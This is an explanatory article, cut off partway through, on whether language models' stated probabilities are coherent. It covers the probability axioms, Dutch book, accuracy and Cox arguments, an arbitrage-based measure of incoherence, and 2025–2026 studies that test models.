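# Probabilistic consistency in AI systems: reliability and the risk of manipulation

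## What does it mean for an AI's probabilities to be consistent?

A set of probabilities is consistent when all of them could come from one probability distribution, meaning a single way of dividing 100% among the possible outcomes. Statisticians and philosophers usually call this property coherence. It now matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, supply many probabilities. People ask them how likely a diagnosis or an election result is, and companies build the answers into software. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes pipelines in which a threshold on a model's probability can decide whether a claim gets flagged or a case goes to a human.

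Suppose that someone asks a model how likely it is to rain in Leeds tomorrow and gets the answer 0.6. Someone else, in a separate chat, asks the same model how likely Leeds is to stay dry, and also gets 0.6. Neither number looks odd alone. But it will either rain or not, so the two numbers ought to add to 1, and they add to 1.2. At least one of them is too high, and anyone who sees both can tell this today, before there has been any weather to check them against. (The comparison is fair only if both chats had the same information. A model that read a new forecast between the two questions could change its answer without any inconsistency.)

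### The axioms and what follows from them

Probability theory assigns numbers to events, where an event is anything that either happens or doesn't. When the number measures how strongly someone believes in the event, philosophers call it a credence. For example, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). People dispute whether language models believe anything, but the rules below apply to their numbers either way.

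Add to the Leeds weather a train that may run late. Tomorrow can then go in four ways, and a forecaster might give 0.20 to rain with a late train, 0.20 to rain with a punctual train, 0.12 to dry weather with a late train and 0.48 to dry weather with a punctual one. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. For a finite list of outcomes like this one there are three, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out formally:

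1. No event has a probability below 0.
2. The whole list has probability 1, since something on it must happen. Here 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.48 = 1.
3. If two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. So rain has 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, and a late train has 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32.

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0. The probability of a late train is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 given rain and 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2 given dry weather. With this definition added, the familiar rules of probability follow.

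- Complements sum to 1: P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If rain has 0.4, dry weather has 0.6.
- A conjunction is never likelier than either of its parts. Rain with a late train has 0.20, below both the 0.40 for rain and the 0.32 for a late train.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Rain or a late train has 0.40 + 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.52. Without the subtraction, the case where both happen would count twice.
- The law of total probability: P(X) is the sum, over every possible case z, of P(z) × P(X given z). For the late train, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.
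- Bayes' rule: P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B). For rain given a late train, 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 0.625.

Bayes' rule comes from writing P(A and B) in two ways, as P(A given B) × P(B) and as P(B given A) × P(A). It is best known as a way to update credences on new evidence. Someone who follows it and learns only that the train was late moves from a credence of 0.4 in rain (the prior) to 0.625 (the posterior). The axioms relate credences held at one time, so the advice to update this way is an additional norm.

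The axioms also put almost no limits on the starting probabilities. A forecaster who began with a probability of 0.9 for rain could satisfy every rule above. The long literature on why credences should obey the axioms at all is mostly about betting losses and accuracy.

Checking the rules one by one can miss an inconsistency. A forecaster might give 0.40 to rain, 0.32 to a late train and 0.80 to at least one of the two. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but the three together are not, because the rule for "or" would make the probability of both rain and a late train 0.40 + 0.32 − 0.80 = −0.08. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses a definition that covers the whole set at once. The stated probabilities are coherent if some distribution over the finest outcomes that the questions can distinguish (here, the four combinations of rain or no rain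 with a late train or no late train) reproduces every one of them. Asking another question can therefore expose an incoherence, but it can't fix one that already exists.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A researcher can get a probability from a language model in three ways, which often give different results. The first is to ask the model to write a number, as one would ask a human forecaster. The other two depend on how the model produces text, which it does one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The second way is to read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token, though Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, note that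 the companies selling the most advanced models often withhold these figures. The third is to ask the same question many times and calculate the share of answers that are "yes".

When a model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text. To write "95", it picks a "9" and then a "5", and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that each digit has its own probability, which the reader never sees. In the experiments of *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of the answer accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in a model's stated confidence, so the written number does not simply report those probabilities.

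Token probabilities depend on the text before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in front of it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "Yes", "yes" and "It will", also split the probability between them, so someone has to decide which tokens to add up.

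Counting repeated answers to measure a model's confidence assumes that a model 70% sure of an answer will give it in 70% of samples, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) explain in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. This may not hold, because the spread of samples comes from a random draw in the software, while a credence is about the world. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution with 0.7 on option A and 0.3 on option B. The model described the distribution correctly but chose A all 200 times they asked it to draw an option. They link the failure to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, because the tuned version sampled worse than the untuned one in all three open model families they compared. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi,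 Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a smaller model gave too much probability to the unlikely option. Given a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, it put 0.678 on "Heads" as its next token.

Studies disagree about which method is best. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities matched the observed frequency of correct answers most closely and written numbers least closely, with repeated samples in between. Using short factual questions and a different way of using token probabilities, Matta and colleagues found that repeated samples did far better than either of the other methods. The task and the exact prompt seem to matter about as much as the method.

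Some of these methods produce probabilities that add to 1 by construction, which can be mistaken for consistency. This happens when a researcher rescales the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", or counts the shares of repeated answers to one question. A more informative test is to ask two questions, "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?", and check whether the probabilities of "yes" add to 1. If both questions are asked in a single chat, the model's earlier answer of 0.6 is in its context, and it can answer 0.4 to match. Andrews and Sarkar's baseline therefore puts each question in a fresh session, which also resembles ordinary use, where different people ask different things. They add that coherence, measured this way, is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything worth calling its beliefs.

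### Accuracy, calibration and other things that coherence is not

A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, and accurate if they are close to what happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

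Calibration also involves outcomes, but across many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An invented example with two forecasters, Anna and Ben, shows how much calibration can differ from coherence. Each day for ten days, both give a probability of rain and, separately, a probability of dry weather.

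| Forecaster | Days | Rain | Dry | Sum | Days it rained | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1–5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1 of 5 | 0.205 |
| Anna | 6–10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 of 5 | 0.205 |
| Ben | 1–5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Ben | 6–10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.65 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated. Her ten forecasts of 0.5 came true five times, her five forecasts of 0.8 four times and her five forecasts of 0.2 once. But her forecasts are incoherent every day, which an examiner who looked only at her rain forecasts, or only at her dry ones, would not notice. Ben's forecasts are coherent, since they add to 1 each day, but they are badly calibrated. The events to which he gave 0.9 happened two times in ten. Andrews and Sarkar give a purer example of this, in which a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150% is coherent whatever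 anyone asks.

Matta and colleagues object to the way researchers normally grade language models, which is by calibration. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the 0.7 doesn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones. Two rival answers to the same question would also get 0.7 each, which adds up to more than 1. Calibration also depends on the choice of questions, so the same model would look badly calibrated if it were graded only on the questions it got wrong. Li and colleagues mention one connection between coherence and calibration, which is that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated.

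Subtraction can understate the size of an inconsistency when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a model gives an event 0.02 and its opposite 0.99, the sum is only 0.01 too high, but the first answer makes the event about twice as likely as the second does. Many researchers therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which turns 0.5 into 0 and spreads out probabilities near 0 or 1. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) notes that a move from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as one from 33% to 50%, and that near the middle a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds also turn Bayes' rule into addition. In the Leeds example, the log-odds of rain start at −0.41. A late train is 2.5 times as likely in rain as in dry weather, so seeing one adds the logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92. The result is 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.625.

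Potash also separates coherence from stability under rewording. His test asks a model for the probability of an event, asks in separate calls for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the law of total probability, and compares the two results. For some items he repeats the test in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". If the difference between the results changes sign as the wording changes, the answers are noisy, and averaging several of them would help. If the difference stays roughly the same under every wording, the incoherence is persistent, and asking again does not remove it. Strictly speaking, a model that gives 0.5 and then 0.7 for the same event on the same information is already incoherent, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A model can also be perfectly stable and incoherent, for example by giving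 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its not happening under every wording.

Logical consistency between yes/no answers is an even coarser standard. Software that turns probabilities into answers at a threshold of 0.5 will answer "no" to both rain and dry weather if each has a probability of 0.45, which is a contradiction. Li and colleagues found this pattern in 196 of 480 pairs of statements and negations when they read token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 become "yes" and "no", which are consistent answers even though the probabilities add to 1.1. Coherent probabilities can also produce answers that contradict each other. If one of three candidates must win an election and each has a one-in-three chance, the same threshold gives "no" for all three.

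## Why should probability judgments obey the axioms of probability?

A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather violates the axioms of probability, but could reasonably ask why that matters. The axioms define what mathematicians mean by a probability. We need a further argument to show that a person's degrees of belief, or the numbers a language model writes, should satisfy them. The best-known argument is that numbers that violate the axioms lead to bets that lose money for certain. Another is that such numbers are less accurate than they need to be, and a third derives the axioms from the idea that two valid ways of reaching an answer should agree.

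### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains in Leeds tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 would consider 60p a fair price, meaning that they would be as willing to buy the ticket at that price as to sell it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on such prices. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) describes his set-up. One person names a price for the ticket, and an opponent then decides which of them must buy it from the other at that price. Unless the first person names a price they consider fair, they risk having to buy for more than they think the ticket is worth or sell for less.

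Our forecaster prices the rain ticket and a matching ticket on dry weather at 60p each. The opponent makes them buy both. They pay £1.20 and get £1 back, because exactly one ticket wins, so they lose 20p in any weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. If both probabilities had been 0.4, the opponent would have bought both tickets for 80p and collected £1. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and even a small discrepancy is enough. In an example from *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both probabilities are 0.51, and the agent pays $1.02 for a certain $1.

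Violating the other axioms also exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, works through the case of the addition rule. Suppose a forecaster gives candidate A a 0.3 chance of winning an election and candidate B a 0.4 chance, but gives only 0.6 to "A or B wins". The opponent sells them a ticket on A and a ticket on B for 70p in total, and buys a ticket on "A or B wins" from them for 60p. If A or B wins, the forecaster collects £1 and pays out £1. If someone else wins, no ticket pays. Either way, the forecaster loses 10p. Similarly, someone who gives 0.9 to an event that is certain will sell a ticket for 90p that must pay £1.

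Frank Ramsey, an English philosopher, had already noticed in the 1920s that anyone who broke the laws of probability "would then stand to lose in any event", as Rabinowicz quotes him. De Finetti's theorem states this precisely. For any finite list of events with stated probabilities, a Dutch book exists if and only if no probability distribution reproduces the whole list. The argument needs the "only if" as well, because if coherent forecasters also faced sure losses, those losses would be no reason to be coherent.

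It is easier to prove the half of the result that says coherent forecasters are safe from Dutch books. Suppose the opponent puts a stake b on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If the event has stated probability p, the opponent's profit from that bet is b × (1 − p) when the event happens and b × (0 − p) when it doesn't. If the forecaster is coherent, some distribution reproduces all the stated probabilities, and we can average the opponent's total profit over all outcomes using that distribution's weights. Each event happens with weight p, so its bet contributes b × (p − p) = 0, and the average is 0. If the opponent profited in every outcome, the average would be above 0, so there is no Dutch book.

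The other half of the result says that for every incoherent list of probabilities, an opponent can find a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The forecaster's two answers can be drawn as a point in a square, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of dry weather on the other. If it rains, the truth is the corner (1, 0), and if it stays dry, the truth is (0, 1). The coherent answers are the weighted averages of these two corners, which form the straight line between them. With more events there are more dimensions, and the weighted averages fill a solid shape with flat sides. An incoherent forecast is a point outside the shape. A flat wall can always be fitted between that point and the shape, and the direction from the point straight towards the wall gives the opponent's stakes. Every possible outcome lies on the far side of the wall, so bets in those proportions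 make money for the opponent in all of them. From (0.6, 0.6) the direction is down and to the left by equal amounts, which means equal bets against rain and against dry weather.

### Accuracy without betting

Many people never gamble, and a chatbot has no money to lose. The accuracy argument uses no bets and is based on how far the probabilities are from the truth. If it rains, the forecaster's 0.6 for rain has a squared error of 0.16 and the 0.6 for dry weather has a squared error of 0.36, a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The forecaster can therefore know in advance that 0.5 and 0.5 will be closer to the truth.

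In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set receives a lower penalty for inaccuracy in every possible outcome, and that this is never true of a coherent set. They credit de Finetti with the version for squared errors. The philosopher James Joyce used the idea in a 1998 argument about rational belief.

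In the picture of the square, total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner where the truth lies. The point on the coherent line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, 0.50. With more events the angle may be wider than a right angle, which makes the incoherent forecast even worse by comparison.

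The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. Predd and colleagues require a proper scoring rule, which gives people no incentive to misstate what they think. Under squared error, for example, someone whose real credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they announce 0.6 and 0.2425 if they announce 0.65. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. That measure also leaves incoherence unpunished. Assigning 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation gives a total penalty of 1.0 whether or not the event happens, the same as assigning 0.5 to each, and no other pair does better in both cases. A doubter could therefore reject the argument by rejecting proper scoring rules, though it would be odd to call something a measure of accuracy when it rewards people for reporting numbers they don't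 believe. Propriety alone is not quite enough for the proof, which also assumes that the score is continuous and adds up event by event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) works out how far one can relax such conditions.

Another limit of the theorem is that it shows the incoherent pair is a poor choice without showing what to replace it with. The only coherent pairs that score better than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains have a probability of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. But suppose the forecaster had excellent evidence for the 0.6 on rain and was careless about dry weather. Then the sensible correction, given the evidence, is 0.6 and 0.4. Its total squared error is 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, so it scores worse than the original pair in dry weather.

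### Two routes to the same answer

The American physicist Richard Cox published a different kind of argument in 1946 and extended it in a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). It involves neither money nor scores. Cox left open what scale to measure plausibility on and asked what rules any scale would have to follow. In modern versions the assumptions are roughly these:

1. The plausibility of a claim, given some evidence, is a real number.
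2. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, given the same evidence.
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is assumed.
4. If there are two valid ways to work out a plausibility, they give the same answer.
5. The rules that combine plausibilities are smooth enough, and a conjunction becomes more plausible when its parts do.

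To see how these assumptions lead to probability, consider three claims: it rains, the train is late, and a passenger misses a meeting. Let x be the plausibility of rain, y the plausibility that the train is late given rain, and z the plausibility that the passenger misses the meeting given both. Under the third assumption, some rule combines two plausibilities into one. A person could combine x with y and then combine the result with z, or combine y with z and then combine x with the result. Both orders give the plausibility that all three things happen, so they must give the same value.

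Multiplication passes this test. With x = 0.4, y = 0.5 and z = 0.3, the first route is 0.2 × 0.3 and the second is 0.4 × 0.15, and both give 0.06. Averaging fails because the two routes give different results. The first averages 0.4 and 0.5 to get 0.45, then averages that with 0.3 to get 0.375. The second averages 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4, then averages that with 0.4 to get 0.4. Mathematicians have shown that any sufficiently regular rule that passes the test for all numbers is multiplication, possibly after a change of scale. A similar argument about "not" shows that, on a suitable scale, the plausibility of a claim and that of its opposite add to 1. The rest of the axioms for finite lists follow.

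The forecaster with two 0.6s might still be consistent "on a suitable scale", because 0.6 may simply be how they write an even chance. Raising all their numbers to the power 1.36 would turn 0.6 into 0.5, and a step in Terenin and Draper's proof makes this kind of correction. But it helps only a forecaster who writes 0.6 for every even chance. It can't help one who gives 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails, 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather. A claim's opposite has to become less plausible as the claim becomes more plausible, so only one value can belong to both a claim and its opposite.

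Cox's proof has a gap, which the computer scientist Halpern explains in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. The argument from two routes shows that the routes agree only for combinations of x, y and z that actually occur among someone's plausibilities. The step to multiplication requires agreement for all numbers, or for a set that comes arbitrarily close to all of them. When there are only finitely many outcomes, only finitely many combinations occur. Halpern constructed a measure of belief on a finite set of outcomes that meets the second and third assumptions, with very smooth rules for "and" and "not", but that no change of scale turns into a probability. He later conceded that Cox had assumed agreement for all numbers, but thought this was a lot to assume. Some authors treat the theorem as settled. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, presents probability as the only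 consistent extension of logic to partial truth and cites Cox for the proof.

Several authors have tried to fill the gap. One correct proof, by the mathematician Jeff Paris, assumes that the plausibilities of the available claims come arbitrarily close to every possible combination. That requires infinitely many claims, so, as Terenin and Draper point out, the theorem would not cover a roll of two dice. They instead assume that the rules must still work if one imagines the same situation happening again. Halpern considered a related repair, which adds irrelevant events such as coin tosses until there are enough claims, but he objected that this requires people to have well-behaved beliefs about things they never meant to consider. *The Inference Framework* (2022) argues instead that a finite list of claims need not come with a finite list of possible degrees of belief.

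These repairs are mathematically sound, but each adds a condition that a doubter could reject. This is less of an obstacle for AI, since one can ask a language model about coin tosses as easily as about the weather. The first assumption, that plausibility is a single number, is more open to dispute because it implies that of any two claims, one must be at least as plausible as the other. Halpern calls this a strong assumption.

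### From a theorem to a measure

De Finetti's theorem gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a forecaster who says 0.51 and 0.51 seems less at fault than one who says 0.9 and 0.9. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, turns the theorem into a measure by asking how much an opponent could be sure of winning. He proposes it both for testing language models and for training them. The opponent chooses a stake for every event, looks at the worst outcome for those stakes, and picks the stakes whose worst outcome is best:

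L(p) = the maximum over stakes b of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (Eᵢ − pᵢ), subject to Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the stake, again negative for a bet against the event. The stake is the amount the ticket pays, not its price. Without the limit on total stakes, an opponent with any Dutch book could keep doubling the bets and the profit, so L(p) would be infinite. With the limit, L(p) is the arbitrage profit, the largest sure profit per unit staked.

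In the rain example, the opponent bets half a unit against rain and half a unit against dry weather by selling the forecaster two half-size tickets at 0.3 each. The opponent collects 0.6 and pays out 0.5 whatever the weather, making a profit of 0.1.

No choice of stakes can guarantee a profit above 0.1, because moving each answer by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.5, makes the forecast coherent. In general, take any coherent set of probabilities q, and let D be the largest difference between q and the stated probabilities p for any single event. If the events have probabilities q, the opponent's average profit is the sum of bᵢ × (qᵢ − pᵢ). This is at most D, because the stakes add up to at most 1 and no difference exceeds D. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it is also at most D. This holds for every coherent q, so the guaranteed profit is at most the smallest possible D.

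The opponent can always reach this limit. Andrews and Sarkar prove this with the minimax theorem, a result from game theory. The bets form a game in which the opponent picks stakes and a rival picks a probability distribution to keep the opponent's average profit low. In a game of this form, it makes no difference who goes first. If the rival goes first, the opponent does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the rival's probability differs most from the stated one, so the rival does best by choosing the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible. The arbitrage profit therefore equals the smallest D such that the whole set can be made coherent by changing each answer by at most D. This also gives a second proof of the harder half of de Finetti's theorem, because if a set is incoherent, at least one answer has to change, so D and the opponent's sure profit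 are both above 0.

The measure also applies to larger sets of answers, such as those of the forecaster in the first section, who gave 0.40 to rain, 0.32 to a late train and 0.80 to at least one of the two. The last answer can be at most the sum of the first two, so it is 0.08 too high. The smallest repair spreads this excess equally over the three answers, raising the first two and lowering the last by about 0.027 each. The opponent can make the same amount in arbitrage profit by betting a third of a unit on rain, a third on a late train and a third against "at least one".

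Because the arbitrage profit equals a distance, it can be compared with rounding error. Rounding to whole percentages moves each answer by at most 0.005, so rounding alone can't produce a profit above 0.005. But the distance is in plain probability, so the measure has the weakness of subtraction described earlier. For example, answers of 0.02 for an event and 0.99 for its opposite give an arbitrage profit of only 0.005.

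Andrews stresses that if the measure is 0, no other test of the axioms could find a fault in the same answers. Calculating the measure means solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly when the number of outcomes is not too large.

### Is a bet a belief?

Critics of the betting argument say that it condemns beliefs for what people might do with them. An essay on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, gives the example of a man called Joachim. He is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. An opponent could make a sure profit by selling him a ticket on the first claim and buying one from him on the second. The essay argues that this shows his credences are irrational only if there is some link between having a credence and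 taking the bet, and it rejects all six links it considers.

Having a credence does not guarantee, either by definition or by a law of nature, that someone will make the matching bet. If it did, a sure loss would count against the credences. As the philosopher David Christensen pointed out, a high credence that one's partner is loving also shows in joy and in plans for the future, and someone could have all of that and still refuse to bet on it. If a credence only makes the bet very likely, the loss may hardly ever happen. For example, if someone has slightly incoherent credences in 1,000 rival possibilities, and each has an independent 99% chance of leading to the bet, the person will make all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 times.

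The essay also rejects as self-defeating the claim that credences require, or at least permit, people to take the bets, because someone with irrational credences ought to correct them before betting. Last, a credence might only provide a reason to bet. But if a buyer believes that a car is two years old and has done 200,000 miles, the first belief provides a reason to buy it for £5,000 and the second provides a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief in turn would lose the buyer £4,500, and the mistake would be using the beliefs one at a time, since there is nothing wrong with the beliefs themselves.

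One reply is that the bets are a symptom and the fault lies deeper. A rain ticket and a dry-weather ticket together are worth exactly £1, yet the forecaster puts a value of £1.20 on them when they come separately. The philosopher Brian Skyrms once took this to mean that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused. Rabinowicz disagrees, because the value of a package need not be the sum of the values of its parts. A knife and a fork together are more useful than two knives. That is a fair point about cutlery but less convincing about small sums of money, where the only thing that matters is the total. (With large sums it has more force. Rabinowicz notes that Immanuel Kant observed in the eighteenth century that someone who will bet one ducat on a belief may balk at ten.)

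The accuracy argument avoids the problem because it doesn't involve bets. The objection is also weaker for a language model than for Joachim. When a company writes software that sets a price or sends an alert based on the model's number, the code determines which action follows from that number. The software does the same thing whether or not the model has beliefs that would lead it to gamble.

### Refusing the package

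Joachim could also protect himself by looking at both bets together. Rabinowicz argues that this is true of Dutch books in general, because anyone who can do the arithmetic and prefers more money to less will see that the bets lose money overall and refuse them. The opponent can therefore exploit only people who decide on each bet separately. The exception is a single bet against a logical certainty, which only someone who is logically confused or indifferent to losing would accept. Rabinowicz concludes that the betting argument supports recommending coherent probabilities to people who are going to make their decisions one at a time.

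This narrows the argument much less for language models than for people, who can sometimes consider all the offers at once. A model that answers thousands of users in separate chats makes its decisions one at a time by design, and no single chat contains all the offers. Rabinowicz adds that considering offers together is harder when they arrive over time, as in a money pump, a series of trades that exploits circular preferences. In a money pump, a persistent opponent can exploit even someone who foresees the later offers.

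A forecaster who refuses the package must still decide which ticket to refuse. Buying either the rain ticket or the dry-weather ticket alone for 60p avoids a sure loss, and the forecaster's probabilities, 0.6 for each, give no reason to prefer one.

### When one number is too precise

In De Finetti's set-up, people must name a single price for buying and selling, but actual traders quote two. Someone who knows little about the weather in Leeds might say the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. They would pay up to 40p for the rain ticket, sell it for 60p or more, and decline to trade in between. If they treat dry weather in the same way, an opponent who sells them both tickets gets at most 80p and has to pay out £1, and one who buys both pays at least £1.20 for a certain £1. This person therefore avoids a Dutch book without having a single probability of rain. Statisticians and philosophers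 call such ranges imprecise probabilities. Cox's theorem does not cover them, because its first assumption is that plausibility is one number. Terenin and Draper mention Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with intervals, as an alternative that this assumption excludes.

Ambiguity aversion, a related attitude, is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a tennis match between two players they have never heard of, whichever player the bet is on. In a model by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a decision maker with a range of probabilities judges each bet by the probability least favourable to it. With the range above, the rain ticket and the dry-weather ticket are each worth 40p, while a ticket on heads is worth 50p. Andrews acknowledges that the standard theory of rational choice rules out this attitude,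 and that some people might want such caution in an AI system that faces real uncertainty. He notes that weaker sets of axioms allow it, and mentions experiments in which language models show ambiguity aversion.

If a model's "probabilities" were really cautious valuations of this kind, they would add up to 0.8, and the arbitrage profit would be 0.1, the same as for 0.6 and 0.6. Someone who reported this as incoherence would be misreading the numbers. Two 0.6s, however, can be defended only as upper limits, since rain and dry weather can each have a probability of at most 0.6. They make no sense as lower limits, because a person willing to pay 60p for each ticket loses 20p on any theory of probability. An answer of "0.6" to a plain question about probability also doesn't indicate that it is a limit. A model that can only narrow the probability down to a range could state the range.

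A drawback of ranges is that they can leave a decision unsettled. Someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 can't tell from that range whether to buy the ticket at 50p, and may have to decide anyway. So imprecision is a serious challenge to the view that everyone should always have exact probabilities, but it doesn't justify exact probabilities that conflict with one another.

### Is it better to be nearly coherent?

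No person satisfies the axioms across everything they believe, and checking whether someone does would take enormous computation. Ten unrelated yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued that getting closer to coherence is worthwhile even for thinkers who can't be perfectly coherent, and has developed a theory of how their degrees of incoherence matter.

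A forecaster can be certain of reducing its error without becoming fully coherent. If it moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent point, its total squared error falls at every step, whatever the outcome. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 lowers the error from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather, and halves the arbitrage profit to 0.05.

Other ways to reduce incoherence do not have this guarantee. Answers of 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather also have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but their total squared error is 1.45 if it stays dry. Correcting violations of one rule at a time can also fail to reduce incoherence. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 each to rain, dry weather, and rain with a late train. Lowering rain to 0.4 makes the first two add to 1, but rain with a late train now has a higher probability than rain. The arbitrage profit remains 0.1.

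Different measures of incoherence can also rank two forecasters differently. Suppose that one gives 0.56 to rain and 0.56 to dry weather, and another gives 0.15 to each of ten candidates in an election that one of them must win. An opponent could sell each forecaster a ticket on every outcome, priced at the forecaster's own probabilities and paying £1 if that outcome occurs. The opponent would make 12p from the first forecaster and 50p from the second, so by this measure the second is worse. Dividing these gains by the total stake, £2 for the first and £10 for the second, gives arbitrage profits of 0.06 and 0.05, and by that measure the first is worse. A comparison between two language models is therefore easiest to interpret when both have answered the same questions.

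## How consistent are the probabilities that current language models give?

Language models often give probabilities that conflict with each other, but the size of the conflict varies widely. In tests from 2026, the best models' answers were typically within two percentage points of being coherent, while the worst model's were about 20 points away. The same model can also do well in one test and badly in another, depending on the questions' subject and whether they are asked together.

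Freedman and Toni (2025) provide an earlier baseline in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They collected 517 claims that nobody can settle for certain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. With GPT-4o's help, they wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, how likely each statement was, and averaged five answers to each question.

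On average across the seven models, the probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 72% of pairs, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. The models gave the more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in only 58% of pairs. The 58% figure understates their consistency, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. If an extra detail makes a claim only slightly less likely, a model that answers in round percentages may give both versions 70%, which is a very small error.

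### Betting against stock forecasts

Adding the probabilities of a claim and its negation catches only one kind of inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar looked for every kind at once by calculating the arbitrage profit, the most that an opponent could be sure of winning per unit staked. They took their questions from the stock market, where one can define many events and know exactly how they are related.

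Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed the stock's returns (its daily percentage price changes) over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company. They scaled these returns to have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, of 1. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 then divided the next day's return into a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise" and "anything except a large fall". Each question went to the model in a fresh session, and the model had to answer to four decimal places. Across all versions of the experiment, they put 365,100 questions to 15 models.

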